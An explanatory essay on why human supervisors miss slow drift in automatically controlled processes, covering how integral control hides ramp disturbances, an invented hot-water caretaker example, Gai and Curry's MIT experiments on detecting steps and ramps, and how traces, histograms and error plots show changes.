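# Why people miss slow drift in automated control, and what follows for human oversight

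## What a supervisor watches and how a control loop hides drift

In supervisory control, a machine controls a process while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Power stations, chemical plants and modern aircraft run this way most of the time. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop that the US National Research Council's human factors committee convened on the subject. In its definition, one or more people set the starting conditions, watch, adjust now and then, and receive information from a computer, while the computer closes the control loop.

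Supervisors tend to notice sudden breakdowns but are much worse at noticing drift, a slow, sustained change in the level of a signal. They can miss drift for four separate reasons, which are easy to confuse: the control loop cancels the drift's effect on the measured value, the display shows no noticeable movement, the supervisor's idea of normal shifts with the signal, or nobody is looking. The loop comes first because it determines what reaches the display.

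The hot water supply of an apartment block can be run by feedback control, which means measuring a result and using the error to correct it. A heat exchanger in the basement warms the tap water, and a valve regulates the flow of hot water from the boiler. An automatic controller reads a thermometer in the outgoing pipe and sends a signal, the controller output, that positions the valve. The set point, the value at which the controller holds the process, is 55 degrees Celsius. The control error is the set point minus the measured temperature. The supervisor is the caretaker, who glances at the panel on his rounds.

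The textbook chapter *PID Control* describes the rule behind most feedback loops, which here turns an error into a valve position. One part of the output is proportional to the present error. This part alone leaves the water slightly too cold when demand is high, because the valve stays further open only while some error remains. The rule therefore includes integral action, in which the controller also sums the error over time and moves the valve in proportion to the total. Any error, however small, then keeps the valve moving, and under a constant load the valve comes to rest only when the error is zero.

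### The displays and the decision

The caretaker's panel can show these signals in three ways. A trace plots a signal against time. A histogram shows how many readings fall into each range of values, which makes their centre and spread easy to see, but not their order. An error plot is a trace of the control error, centred on zero.

Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, describes normal supervision as a search task. The supervisor knows the set points and the tolerable errors around them, and scans many instruments to check that every value is within tolerance. The error plot seems ideal for this search because every loop in the building has the same target, zero, and the caretaker doesn't have to remember that one pipe should be at 55 degrees and another at 70.

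A step is a sudden change that then stays constant. A ramp is a change that grows at a steady rate, which makes it the simplest model of drift. On a trace, a step appears as an edge, while a ramp appears only as a slope, and how steep it looks depends on how many hours the screen covers. On a histogram, a large step can split the readings into two clusters, while a ramp widens a single cluster, so it looks like extra noise.

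Moray argues that because instruments and the nervous system are always noisy, interpreting any reading is a statistical decision. Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, summarises a common account of how people make that decision. The operator compares the process with an internal model of how it should behave and reports a failure when the difference exceeds a subjective criterion. Reporting a real change is a hit, failing to report one is a miss, and reporting a change when none has occurred is a false alarm.

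Moving the criterion reduces either false alarms or misses and increases the other. Suppose the thermometer's noise is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, and the caretaker calls the plumber whenever a single reading is more than 0.4 degrees below the set point. Noise alone will then produce a false alarm on about 2% of readings. If the water really has cooled by 0.2 degrees, he will catch it on 16% of readings. If he lowers his threshold to 0.2 degrees, he will catch it on 50% of readings, but his false alarms will rise to 16%. Both rates can improve together only if the thermometer is less noisy, he uses more readings, or the water cools by more.

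Attwood (1969), in *The Interaction Between Human and Automatic Control*, studied paper mill operators who set the weight of the paper by hand with a valve. On one machine the paper ran steadily 0.3 lb heavy against a target of 22.9 lb for three hours, and nobody touched the valve. Then the shift changed and the schedule called for a lighter grade. The new operator's first settings were good, but he kept correcting after each test result, and the weight swung up and down until four in the morning. The valve finished exactly where he had first put it. A speaker in the discussion printed with the paper thought the earlier operator had not missed an error, but had learned how unreliable his readings were and left the valve alone. The offset was a little over 1% and the usual tolerance was about 5%, so the speaker may well have been right. An observer could not tell from the operator's inaction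 whether he had missed the offset or sensibly chosen not to chase noise.

Attwood also has some evidence that people control a system better when they can see a trace of its past readings rather than a single number. He built a laboratory version of the task from a kettle, a long copper pipe and a thermometer, and asked people to bring the water to a new temperature. People who saw only the thermometer easily drove the system into oscillation. People who had a chart recorder did better on their first attempt than the others did on any attempt. Different people took part in each condition, and Attwood shows selected charts, not statistics, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

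### Why the error plot stays flat

As limescale builds up in the heat exchanger, the valve must open further to deliver the same heat. In effect, the scale takes away valve travel at a steady rate r. Engineers treat this as a disturbance at the process input, which means it adds to or subtracts from the controller's output.

Write e for the control error, u for the controller output, K for the proportional gain and Ki for the integral gain, which sets how fast the valve moves for a given error. The controller's rule is

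u = K·e + Ki·∫e dt

The heat exchanger responds to u minus the lost travel, r·t. For the temperature to hold steady, that difference must stay constant, so u has to rise at rate r. Differentiating the rule gives

du/dt = K·de/dt + Ki·e

Once the loop has settled into the ramp, the error no longer changes and de/dt is zero. What remains is r = Ki·e, or

e = r/Ki

The chapter *Controller Design* provides a cross-check using transfer functions. At low frequencies, the transfer function from a disturbance at the process input to the process variable is approximately s/Ki, where s stands for differentiation in time. The response to a ramp disturbance of slope r therefore settles at about r/Ki.

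The result contains no term for the proportional gain, the heat exchanger or, more importantly, time. The error depends on how fast the scale is forming, not on how much has already formed, so it is the same after one hour as after forty. The accumulated damage appears only in u, which climbs at rate r the whole time.

A better controller hides drift more thoroughly from anyone watching the error. *Controller Design* treats a large Ki as a sign that a loop rejects disturbances well, and doubling Ki halves the steady error left by a ramp. According to JuliaHub's software documentation, *Integral action*, a controller with two integrators removes that error. The caretaker's error plot would then stay centred on zero while scale built up in the heat exchanger.

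### Fifty hours of fouling

In an invented but plausible example, the valve must move 1% of its travel an hour, or about 0.0167% a minute, to offset fouling. If Ki is 2% of travel per minute for each degree of error, the steady error is 0.0167 / 2, or about 0.008 degrees.

The thermometer's noise is 0.2 degrees, about 24 times larger than the error caused by fouling. The caretaker who calls the plumber at 0.4 degrees would raise a false alarm on 2.3% of readings without fouling, and would call on 2.5% with it, so a call is almost no evidence of fouling. Real limescale would build up more slowly and be even harder to detect, because at 1% a day the error falls below a thousandth of a degree.

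Meanwhile the valve, which started half open, opens by another 1% every hour until it is fully open after 50 hours. *PID Control* says that when an actuator reaches its limit, "the feedback loop is broken". The valve then stays fully open regardless of the temperature. If each percent of valve travel changes the water temperature by half a degree, the water now cools by half a degree an hour, and the error plot starts to move.

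Without a controller, the water would have cooled at the same half a degree an hour from the start. The caretaker would have noticed on the first morning, when half the valve's travel was still available to correct it. The controller spared the residents 25 degrees of cooling but used up that entire reserve. In a badly designed controller, the integral sum also keeps growing while the valve is stuck at its limit, a fault engineers call windup. Even after the plumber has cleaned the exchanger, the valve can then stay wide open until the water has been too hot for long enough to bring the sum back down.

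This pattern recurs in real accidents. Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation*, writing that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by acting against the changes it causes, so that trends become apparent only when they are beyond control. She insisted that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and that the automation should itself monitor the variables for unusual movement. She also recommended showing target values on the displays, which helps when a variable leaves its band but not here, because the temperature agrees with its target for 50 hours.

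Moray's definition of failure has the same problem. He defines failure as a permanent change that keeps the output variables outside their desired range for so long that the system cannot recover without intervention. By that definition, nothing has failed until about hour 50. Until then, a caretaker who searches for departures from the set point, as Moray describes, will not detect the drift even if they make no mistakes.

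The temperature errors contain evidence of slow drift, even when no single reading reveals it. *Controller Design* proves that the total error after a step, added up over time, equals the size of the step divided by Ki. If the exchanger suddenly loses 10% of valve travel, that total is 5 degree-minutes. Over a ten-minute recovery, the error averages half a degree, which anybody watching will see. If the same 10% disappears over ten hours, the total is still 5 degree-minutes, but the error at any moment is too small to notice. Adding up the errors makes the drift visible. Statistical control charts can do that kind of sum, but the controller already does it, and the panel shows the running total as the valve position.

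The caretaker should mostly watch the valve, though its signal is not clean. In an apartment building, the valve swings widely every morning as people shower, so a drift of 1% an hour is easy to miss unless someone compares readings from the same hour, such as 3 a.m. on consecutive nights. The panel may also show the position the controller has commanded rather than the position the valve has reached. According to *Loop and Performance Assessment*, wear gives valves friction and hysteresis (a lag between command and movement), and valves are the major source of trouble in single loops. Valves are also often over-sized, according to the same chapter. In a fouling exchanger, an over-sized valve has a bigger reserve, so the quiet period before the reserve runs out is longer.

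Bainbridge's wider complaint was that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates this complaint four decades later. The error plot is a literal example, since the controller is responding to an average error of 0.008 degrees, which no person could pick out by eye.

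### Three places where drift can enter

The limescale is a disturbance at the process input, which is the most favourable case. The true temperature stays correct until the valve reaches the end of its travel, and the valve trace shows the drift throughout.

A drifting sensor is worse. Suppose the thermometer begins to read too high, by a tenth of a degree more each week. The controller holds the reading at 55 degrees, so it lets the water cool. After a year the panel still reads 55 and the water is just under 50. The error plot is flat, as before, but the true temperature has fallen by the full amount of the sensor's error. According to the equations in *Controller Design*, for slow changes, a measurement error of size n shifts the real variable by −n and the controller output by −n divided by the static gain of the process, which here is the change in temperature per percent of valve travel.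 At half a degree per percent, the valve closes by about 10% over the year. This is only weak evidence of a fault, since a warm summer could have the same effect. Fouling moves the valve the opposite way, so if scale builds up in the exchanger while the thermometer drifts upward, the two effects can cancel. Every trace on the panel is then level while the water gets steadily colder. Detecting this takes a check from outside the loop, such as a second thermometer or a resident noticing that the tap water is cooler.

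People can also introduce drift by repeatedly adjusting the set point, even when all the equipment is working properly. The caretaker lowers it by half a degree to save fuel, nobody complains, and a month later he lowers it by another half. Each time, the controller brings the water to the new value within minutes and the error returns to zero. Eight such adjustments add up to 4 degrees, but the error plot doesn't show this drop because it shows only the difference between the temperature and the set point, which have fallen together. A plot of the temperature itself does show the drop if it goes back far enough.

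Attwood found something similar in paper mills, where the men adjusted a valve by hand rather than a set point. On one machine the official target was 14 lb. When he pressed the operators, they said they would act if the weight fell to 13.8 or rose to 14.4, which puts the middle of their range at 14.1, and in practice they preferred to run heavy. The working target differed from the official one and nobody had laid down the limits, but Attwood does not show that the target had crept upward over the years. His remedy was to write the limits down. For the caretaker, that would mean checking each new setting against the original 55 degrees rather than last month's setting.

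## The MIT experiments on noticing a drifting signal

The caretaker's valve trace contains the drift, but he still has to notice it among the morning peaks. In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, Gai (1975) measured how long people take to notice a change in a noisy signal, using steps and ramps on the same display. He and his thesis adviser then published the theory in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks* (Gai and Curry, 1976), which describes the observer as a simple detector with three adjustable parameters. This detector would eventually catch any drift that kept growing, so the model helps narrow down why real supervisors can miss one.

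### Two observers and a moving bar

Each observer watched a horizontal bar move up and down on a computer display, with two fixed marks showing the centre line. A program generated the movement from smoothed random numbers, so the bar moved smoothly around the centre. Its distance from the centre had a bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of one sixteenth of the display's height. A few seconds into every interval, the program began to add an offset to the bar's position, so the bar kept moving as before but around a different centre. The observer pressed one button for an upward change and another for a downward one.

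The two observers, whom Gai calls A.C. and B.C., were graduate students in his laboratory. Each session had 160 intervals. Gai told the observers that a change would occur in every interval, in either direction and in one of four equally likely sizes. They had to answer as soon as they could, and could answer only once. Before each session they watched the normal signal until they said they were familiar with it, and then saw samples of the changes.

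In the first session, the changes were steps of 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations. Gai spread each step over one second so that observers could not simply spot the jump. Each interval lasted until the observer answered.

| Step (standard deviations) | A.C.: mean detection time (s) | A.C.: size × time | B.C.: mean detection time (s) | B.C.: size × time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.9 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
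| 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 5.15 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 9.3 |

Halving the step roughly doubled the detection time, so step size multiplied by detection time stayed fairly constant for each observer. An analysis of variance found no significant difference in this product across the four step sizes for either observer. This does not prove that the product is constant, because the test had only 32 responses per size and the times varied widely. For the smallest step, A.C.'s times had a mean of 20.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

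The pattern is evidence against one simple rule, which the caretaker used when he called the plumber after a single bad reading. Suppose an observer responds whenever the bar is more than 3 standard deviations from the old centre. After a step of 3 standard deviations, half of all readings are beyond the limit in the direction of the step. After a step of 0.5, only about 0.6% are, roughly 80 times fewer. If observers followed this rule, detection times for the largest and smallest steps would differ by much more than the observed factor of about five.

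### A predictor and a running total

Gai built a two-stage model to explain these times. The first stage predicts where the bar will be, and the second adds up the prediction errors.

The predictor is a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating a fluctuating quantity from noisy readings. It forecasts the bar's next position from its past positions, compares the forecast with what the observer sees, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error. Gai assumes that the observer has learned how the bar normally moves and misreads its position slightly, with errors about a sixth the size of the bar's own swings. As long as the bar keeps moving normally, the prediction errors average zero and one error doesn't help predict the next. That makes them easier to interpret than raw positions, because a bar that is high now will probably still be high a fifth of a second later.

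After a step, the filter follows part of the shift, but its forecasts are still based on a bar that returns to the old centre. The errors are therefore biased in one direction, by a constant fraction of the step, for as long as the step lasts.

Gai first tried assuming that people respond to one large prediction error. He worked out the error at the moment of each response, allowing for reaction time, and found nothing special about it. He then turned to sequential analysis, Abraham Wald's statistical method for choosing between two hypotheses when it is possible to keep collecting data. Write x for a prediction error, measured in its own standard deviations. Suppose that these errors average zero normally and θ after a change. Each new error then shifts the logarithm of the odds in favour of a change by θx − θ²/2, and after many readings the total shift is

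θ × Σ(x − θ/2)

The observer subtracts a small allowance, θ/2, from each error, adds up what remains and reports a change when the total passes a limit. Gai set the rates of false alarms and misses at 5% each, which in Wald's original test means waiting until the evidence favours a change by 19 to 1.

Wald's test is a flawed description of monitoring because it assumes that the process is either normal throughout or faulty throughout. A supervisor watches a process that runs normally for a long time and then fails. The total would keep falling while the process ran normally, and evidence of a failure would have to cancel all the earlier evidence of normal operation before the total could rise to the limit. Gai borrowed a remedy from Chien, an engineer who had worked on navigation sensors, which is to reset the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. The resets cause extra false alarms,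 so the limit has to be somewhat higher. The model keeps one total for upward changes and another for downward ones. CUSUM, a control chart that adds up small deviations from a baseline, uses the same arithmetic.

The three adjustable parameters are the size of the misreading, the accepted error rates and the assumed change θ. Gai chose them by trial and error, though he had a basis for the false alarm rate, since the observers had pressed a button too early in 8 of about 150 intervals. He kept the same values for the ramps, so the agreement he found there is stronger evidence for the model than if he had refitted it.

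Both the allowance and the filter's partial tracking matter little when the change is large, and without them the model is easy to work out by hand. The observer just adds up the deviation from the old centre until the total reaches a limit A. After a step of size m, the total after time T is m × T. It reaches A when

T = A/m

The constant product in the table, A, is about 11 for A.C. and about 8 for B.C., in standard deviations multiplied by seconds.

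### Slower ramps, smaller deviations

With a ramp, the deviation grows while the observer is adding it up. At a rate s, the deviation after t seconds is s × t, so the total after T seconds is s × T²/2. Setting this equal to A gives

T = √(2A/s)

A ramp four times slower should therefore take only twice as long to notice, whereas an observer who waited for the bar's centre to move a fixed distance would take four times as long.

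In the third session, the ramps rose or fell at 1/12, 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2 of a standard deviation per second. The slowest ramp took 12 seconds to move the bar's centre by one sixteenth of the display's height.

| Ramp (standard deviations per second) | A.C.: mean detection time (s) | A.C.: deviation by then | B.C.: mean detection time (s) | B.C.: deviation by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
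| 1/6 | 9.22 | 1.5 | 9.85 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 6.77 | 2.3 | 7.07 | 2.4 |
| 1/2 | 5.32 | 2.7 | 5.70 | 2.9 |

The fastest ramp was six times as fast as the slowest. If observers waited for a fixed deviation, they would take six times as long to notice the slowest ramp as the fastest. If they added up errors over time, they would take √6, or about 2.4, times as long. Both observers took 2.3 times as long. The quantity s × T²/2, which is constant in the error-adding model, ranged from 6.3 to 7.6 for A.C. and from 7.3 to 8.3 for B.C.

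The observers took longer to notice slower ramps but, unexpectedly, noticed them at a smaller deviation (see the deviation columns). This follows from the formula, because the deviation at detection is s × T, or √(2As), which shrinks as the ramp slows. A slower ramp gives the observer more time to collect evidence, and the extra time more than makes up for the weaker signal.

Gai tested steps and ramps separately, but the model should also predict one from the other, since the same person should use the same limit for both. B.C.'s average A in the step session was 8.4, which gives predicted ramp times of 14.2, 10.1, 7.1 and 5.8 seconds, all within about a second of the times in the table. The predictions were less accurate for A.C., who was 17% to 25% quicker than predicted on all four ramps. The predicted times ranged from 16.4 seconds for the slowest ramp to 6.7 for the fastest. A.C. had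 apparently become willing to answer on less evidence, perhaps because of practice or because the session in between had a deadline.

Detection times were also more consistent for the ramps. Their standard deviation for the slowest ramp was 3.4 seconds for A.C. and 3.8 for B.C., against 10 and 8 seconds for the smallest step. The model accounts for this too, because random noise of a given size has less effect on when the total reaches its limit if the total is climbing faster. At the limit, the total was growing by 0.5 a second for the smallest step, and by about 1 a second and still speeding up for the slowest ramp.

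### What a deadline did to the limit

In the second session, Gai used the same steps but ended every interval after exactly ten seconds. A.C.'s mean time for the smallest step fell from 20.9 seconds to 4.4, and B.C.'s from 17.0 to 4.8. Much of this drop was unavoidable, because the change began about four seconds into the interval and left only six seconds to respond. But A.C. also sped up on the largest step, from 4.2 seconds to 2.6, despite already responding well within the limit.

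Size multiplied by time was no longer constant. For A.C. it was 2.2 for the smallest step and 7.7 for the largest. Gai could fit the new times by letting the accepted false alarm rate rise as the interval went on. A rising rate makes sense for people who know that a change must occur, because a guess near the end carries little risk. Gai counted a false alarm only when an observer pressed a button before the change began, so a late guess in the wrong direction would not have counted as one.

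The limit A is therefore partly a choice, because it depends on what the observer expects and on the consequences of being wrong, as well as on what the observer can see. Someone who expects a change within ten seconds can set a low limit. A caretaker who has called the plumber twice for nothing will probably set a higher one. By the formulas above, an observer with four times the limit takes four times as long to notice a step and twice as long to notice a ramp.

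### How far the results reach

Nearly everything about the experiment favoured the two observers. They had only one bar to watch and no other tasks. They knew that every interval contained a change, and they had hundreds of intervals to learn that it always began between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds after the start. Both were also in the same laboratory as the experimenter and knew the terminology of decision theory. Their results can show that people are able to add up small errors over 10 or 20 seconds, but not what a typical operator does. The experiment also didn't test ramps lasting minutes or hours.

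Gai later asked two people to monitor simulated automatic landings. He noticed that their enthusiasm had faded by the end of the first set, because monitoring was all they did. He paid them $4 an hour for the next set.

Gai and Curry report good agreement between the model and those landing experiments. But when Gai made the instrument failures come on more slowly, with a time constant of 20 seconds, he had to change the assumed size θ to get a good fit. The numbers from one task may therefore not carry over to another, especially one with slower drift.

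The most direct follow-up on ramps came from the Netherlands. In *An experimental analysis of human monitoring behavior in multivariable failure detection tasks*, Wewerinke added ramps to noisy signals on one or more displays and asked people to detect and diagnose them. He varied how fast the signals fluctuated, the number of displays, whether the displays were correlated, the size of the failures, and whether people knew what type of failure to expect. He recorded detection times, false alarms, eye movements, and how far the display had moved when people responded. The results broadly agreed with a model of the same type, in which an estimator is followed by a sequential decision.

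Wewerinke also concluded from the display deviations that people had used a constant detection strategy. That fits a model in which people respond once the accumulated evidence reaches a fixed limit. Under such a model, the deviation at which they respond would still vary with the speed of the ramp. He measured heart rate and skin resistance too. These changed only with the number of displays and with whether people knew the type of failure in advance, so they gave no sign that harder-to-see ramps took more physical effort.

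With several displays, an observer also has to decide where to look. Kleinman and Curry (1977), in *Some New Control Theoretic Models for Human Operator Display Monitoring*, modeled one person who samples instruments to detect failures quickly and another who samples them to keep track of the system's state. Gai's observers didn't have to choose where to look, because the change always appeared in the single bar they were watching.

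*A model and experimental analysis of pilot decision making behaviour* tested four experienced airline pilots when failure was not certain, with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8. It compared their detection times with the same kind of model, then considered how to extrapolate to rarer failures. Even a probability of 0.2 is far higher than what a supervisor meets in ordinary work.

### Why adding up errors cannot explain missed drift

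If the formula for ramps held for very slow drift, people could notice absurdly small changes. A ramp 10,000 times slower than the slowest one in the experiment would take 100 times as long to notice, or a little over 20 minutes. By then the bar's centre would have moved by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is less than a thousandth of the screen's height on the original display.

Noise is one obstacle, because it adds up too. A rough calculation from the smoothing that Gai used shows that noise alone produces a total with a standard deviation of about 0.8 times the square root of the elapsed seconds. After 100 seconds that is about 8, as large as B.C.'s limit. Someone who kept adding for a whole shift would report changes that had not happened. The allowance θ/2 protects against this by subtracting a little from every error, but it also means that a constant offset smaller than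 the allowance never builds up. A ramp eventually exceeds the allowance, so even the full model will detect any ramp that continues for long enough.

Something else must therefore explain why an attentive supervisor misses a drift that is plainly visible in the record. Two mechanisms could explain it, but neither is part of Gai's model. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

The first is forgetting. Suppose the total leaks away with a time constant t1, so that without new errors it would lose about 63% of its value in a time t1. Write d for the deviation and S for the total:

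dS/dt = d − S/t1

Under a constant deviation d, S rises until the leak balances the input, at d × t1. It can reach the limit A only if d is greater than A/t1, so forgetting sets a minimum deviation that a person can notice. A ramp always exceeds this minimum eventually. A very slow ramp behaves almost like a constant deviation, so the observer notices it when it reaches about A/t1, however slow it is.

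The experiment gives a rough lower bound for the time constant t1. If B.C.'s total had leaked with a t1 of 15 seconds, the floor would have been 8/15, or 0.53 standard deviations, and the smallest step would have reached the limit only by chance. But B.C. noticed that step after 17 seconds on average. A t1 of one minute would fit the data about as well as perfect memory would.

The second mechanism is a moving baseline. Suppose the observer's idea of the normal level follows the signal with a time constant t2. Write z for the signal and b for the baseline:

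db/dt = (z − b)/t2

If the signal rises at a steady rate s, the baseline soon rises at the same rate, and the gap between them settles at s × t2. This gap, like the caretaker's steady control error r/Ki, does not grow as the drift continues.

A moving baseline alone would not defeat an observer with perfect memory, because even a tiny constant gap adds up in the end. Combined with forgetting, it does. The total now settles at s × t1 × t2, so the observer never notices a ramp slower than

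s = A/(t1 × t2)

If A is 8, t1 is one minute and t2 is ten minutes, any ramp slower than 0.8 standard deviations an hour goes unnoticed. If the signal drifts at half that rate, and noise is ignored, an observer who adds up perfectly would report the drift after about 6 minutes. A moving baseline alone would delay the report to about 7 minutes, and forgetting alone to about 21. An observer with both would still not have reported it after ten hours, when the signal was 4 standard deviations from where it began. The same observer would notice a sudden step of one standard deviation in about nine seconds.

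Real noise would blur this boundary, because chance would often carry the total over the limit even with a ramp just below the critical rate. But an observer with a limit of 8 would also raise false alarms throughout the shift. The natural response would be to raise the limit, and the observer would then miss faster ramps as well.

Gai's experiment was very unlikely to reveal a moving baseline, because the intervals were too short and the two fixed marks on the display showed observers where the old centre was. A supervisor without such marks has to remember the old centre.

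The thesis does contain evidence that an earlier judgement can make people reluctant to change their answer as a signal gets stronger. In a separate experiment, Gai had two observers give a decision after every interval, and the signal became easier to detect with each one. They tended to repeat their last decision even when it was wrong. Their answers in the first interval, when the signal was hardest to detect, influenced the answers that followed. Gai found that the sequence affected their willingness to change their answer but not their ability to see the signal. He suggested that changing an answer would have meant admitting an error.

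## Judging spread and error from traces, histograms and error plots

Gai's observers had to notice that the centre of a moving bar had shifted. A process can also deteriorate while its average stays on target, by becoming more variable or more sluggish.

If the valve in the caretaker's basement starts to stick, the controller's running sum grows until the signal is strong enough to free the valve, which then jumps too far. The water temperature overshoots 55 degrees, the sum shrinks, and the valve sticks again on the way back. The temperature swings above and below 55 degrees all day. Integral action still holds the average at 55, but it does not limit the swings.

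If scale forms on the thermometer, the reading lags behind the water temperature and misses its quick fluctuations, but its average over a day is still correct.

On a trace, a more variable process makes taller swings around the same line, while a more sluggish one makes fewer, broader swings. Taller swings look like trouble, but a supervisor could easily mistake sluggishness for an improvement because it makes the trace smoother.

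### How large a change in spread people notice

Gai's thesis adviser later measured how well people notice such changes. Curry and Govindaraj (1977), in *The human as a detector of changes in variance and bandwidth*, used random signals whose variance or bandwidth could change. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and bandwidth describes how quickly a signal can fluctuate.

The four kinds of signal combined a typical swing of one or three seconds with a damping ratio of 0.2 or 0.707. A signal with a damping ratio of 0.2 keeps ringing, so it looks like a wave that swells and fades. At 0.707, the ringing dies almost at once and the movement looks more ragged.

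The thresholds come from an adaptive staircase, a procedure that makes the change smaller after correct answers and larger after mistakes. The size of the change settles near the level at which the person is right a fixed share of the time. A person may therefore sometimes notice a change smaller than the threshold and sometimes miss one of that size.

The threshold for bandwidth was about 9% of the normal value for three of the signals and 12% for the slow, ringing signal (three seconds, 0.2). The thresholds for variance averaged 17%, and the threshold for the slow, ringing signal was 32%.

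The units mostly explain why people may seem twice as good at noticing bandwidth. The standard deviation determines the height of the swings on the screen, and it rises by only 8% when the variance rises by 17%, and by 15% when the variance rises by 32%.

Both kinds of change also alter how fast the signal moves. For signals of this type, the typical speed is proportional to the standard deviation multiplied by the natural frequency. At the usual thresholds, a change in variance alters the speed by about 8%, and a change in bandwidth with constant variance alters it by about 9%. For the slow, ringing signal, the figures are 15% and 12%. Observers may have used speed as the cue for both tasks. Consistent with this, Curry and Govindaraj found that, for changes above the threshold, the change in root-mean-square speed roughly accounted for how long people took to respond.

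The slow, ringing signal was probably hardest because its swings naturally grow and shrink. Its swells fade with a time constant of about 2.4 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds or less for the other three signals, so an observer has to watch longer to tell a lasting increase from an ordinary swell. This can't be the whole explanation, because the time constants of the other three signals also differ from one another.

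Curry and Govindaraj fitted a model with the same two stages as Gai's, a Kalman filter followed by a modified version of Wald's test. In their version, the filter takes the signal's speed as input rather than the signal's position, and the test is for a change in the variance of the prediction errors rather than in their average. The predictions agreed moderately well with the data. Simpler rules, such as counting how often the signal crosses a certain level, also described the results but had no link to the model for shifts in the average.

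An observer who relies on speed can barely detect slow drift. On the three-second signal, the typical speed is about 2.1 standard deviations per second, and a drift of one standard deviation an hour adds less than a seven-thousandth of that. A supervisor could be good at sensing that a process has begun to fluctuate faster, but that skill would not help them notice that its average is moving.

Judging spread also takes more data than judging an average. Suppose a change becomes visible when it is twice as large as the typical chance error in the estimate. Seeing a shift of half a standard deviation in the average then takes 16 independent readings, while seeing a 17% change in variance takes about 280.

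### The same readings drawn two ways

A histogram seems the natural display for judging spread. In *Techniques for Displaying Multivariate Data on Cathode Ray Tubes*, Danchak (1981) sorted 65 kinds of chart for designers of nuclear control rooms. He classed histograms as techniques for showing distributions and line charts as techniques for locating points in space or time. The difference matters for drift because drift is a change over time.

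In this example, the caretaker notes the valve position on each of two heat exchangers at 3 a.m. on twelve nights. Each x below is one reading, and in the two traces the nights run from left to right.

```
Valve    Exchanger A     Exchanger B     Histogram
open     (trace)         (trace)         (A or B)
52%      ...x........    ..........x.    x
51%      .x......x...    ........x..x    xx
50%      ......x..x.x    .....x.x.x..    xxx
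49%      ..x..x....x.    ..x.x.x.....    xxx
48%      x...x.......    x..x........    xx
47%      .......x....    .x..........    x
```

Both exchangers produced the same twelve readings in a different order, so their histograms are identical. Exchanger A is steady, and its valve averages 49.5% open over both the first six nights and the last six. Exchanger B is fouling, and its average rises from 48.5% to 50.5%. The caretaker cannot tell from the histogram which exchanger needs cleaning. For the same reason, a histogram cannot show that a process has become more sluggish if its readings still cover the same range in the same proportions.

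The caretaker could recover some of the lost information by drawing one histogram for the first six nights and another for the last six, which would show change over time like a trace with only two points.

Exchanger B also looks calmer because its valve position changes by an average of 1.2 percentage points from one night to the next, compared with 2.2 for exchanger A. (Shuffling the readings at random gives an average change of about 1.7 points, so A varies slightly more from night to night than it would by chance.) A caretaker who judged the exchangers by these nightly changes would send the plumber to A, which is the wrong one.

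In practice he would compare a histogram that contains drift with an older one that does not. Suppose the readings drift at a steady rate over the period that the histogram covers, by a total of D standard deviations of the noise. The standard deviation of the histogram is then larger than before by a factor of

√(1 + D²/12)

A drift of one standard deviation widens the histogram by 4%, a drift of two by 15%, and a drift of three by 32%. If people were as sensitive to the width of a histogram as Curry and Govindaraj's observers were to the variance of a moving signal, the drift would have to reach about 1.4 standard deviations before they noticed the widening. That figure is unreliable because the two tasks are so different. The centre of the histogram also moves, by half the total drift, and this shift may be easier to notice than the widening if the display marks the old centre. If the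 process was steady for most of the period and drifted only at the end, the late readings form a tail on one side and the histogram looks slightly skewed.

Noise can hide a small shift on a trace. According to *An experiment in graphical perception*, people can read the local rate of change from a graph by judging the slopes of the segments that join successive points. On a noisy trace, those slopes are a poor guide to drift. If the average drifts by one standard deviation over 100 readings, each segment contains a hundredth of a standard deviation of drift, while noise typically moves the line by 1.4 standard deviations between readings, about 140 times as much. The viewer has to ignore the individual segments and judge the path of the whole band of readings. This is easier on a display that compresses many hours into a narrow width, but brief disturbances are hardest to see on such a display.

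How much a graph helps also depends on what the viewer is looking for. *Detecting changes in dynamic functions with tables and graphs* (2000) compared how people detected changes in the amplitude of a fluctuating quantity using a table of numbers or a graph. Performance differed greatly between the two displays when the amplitude could rise or fall, but much less when it could only rise. The paper concludes that participants adapted their method to the changes they expected, and that graphs have the advantage when the information has a structure and the task requires people to use it.

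A likely reason is that an increase in amplitude eventually produces an unusually large number, which stands out even in a table. A decrease produces no unusual number, so people can notice it only by seeing that the usual peaks are missing from the pattern. Faults of this kind include a scaled-up thermometer that smooths its own readings and a sensor that is slowly failing.

Designers can magnify the vertical scale of an error plot around zero. For the thermometer with a noise of 0.2 degrees, a band that contains about 95% of the readings fills less than 1% of the height of a temperature trace that runs from 0 to 100 degrees, and a doubling of the spread would be hard to see. On an error plot from −1 to +1, the same band fills 40% of the height, and a doubling would be obvious. The benefit disappears if the software rescales the axis to fit the latest data, because readings that have become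 twice as variable then fill the same part of the screen as before.

There is more advice about which of these displays to choose than measurement of how quickly people notice drift on them. Danchak complained that designers of process displays followed precedent without evidence. He tried nine techniques on fifteen variables from a test reactor, using data from normal running, a loss of steam load and a small pipe break. He rated three as very adequate: circular profiles, fourfold circular displays and Chernoff faces, which are cartoon faces whose features change with the readings. Bar charts and schematic diagrams of the plant did less well. But he did not time people's responses, and a pipe break is much more abrupt than fouling.

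### How large an error makes people react

The engineers Phatak and Bekey proposed in 1969 that people react when either the error or the error rate (how fast the error is changing) exceeds a definite limit. They were describing a pilot who is steering by hand when the aircraft's behaviour suddenly changes. The pilot has learned how large the errors normally get. When an error falls outside that range, he concludes that something has changed, then makes further yes-or-no decisions to work out what has changed and how to adapt.

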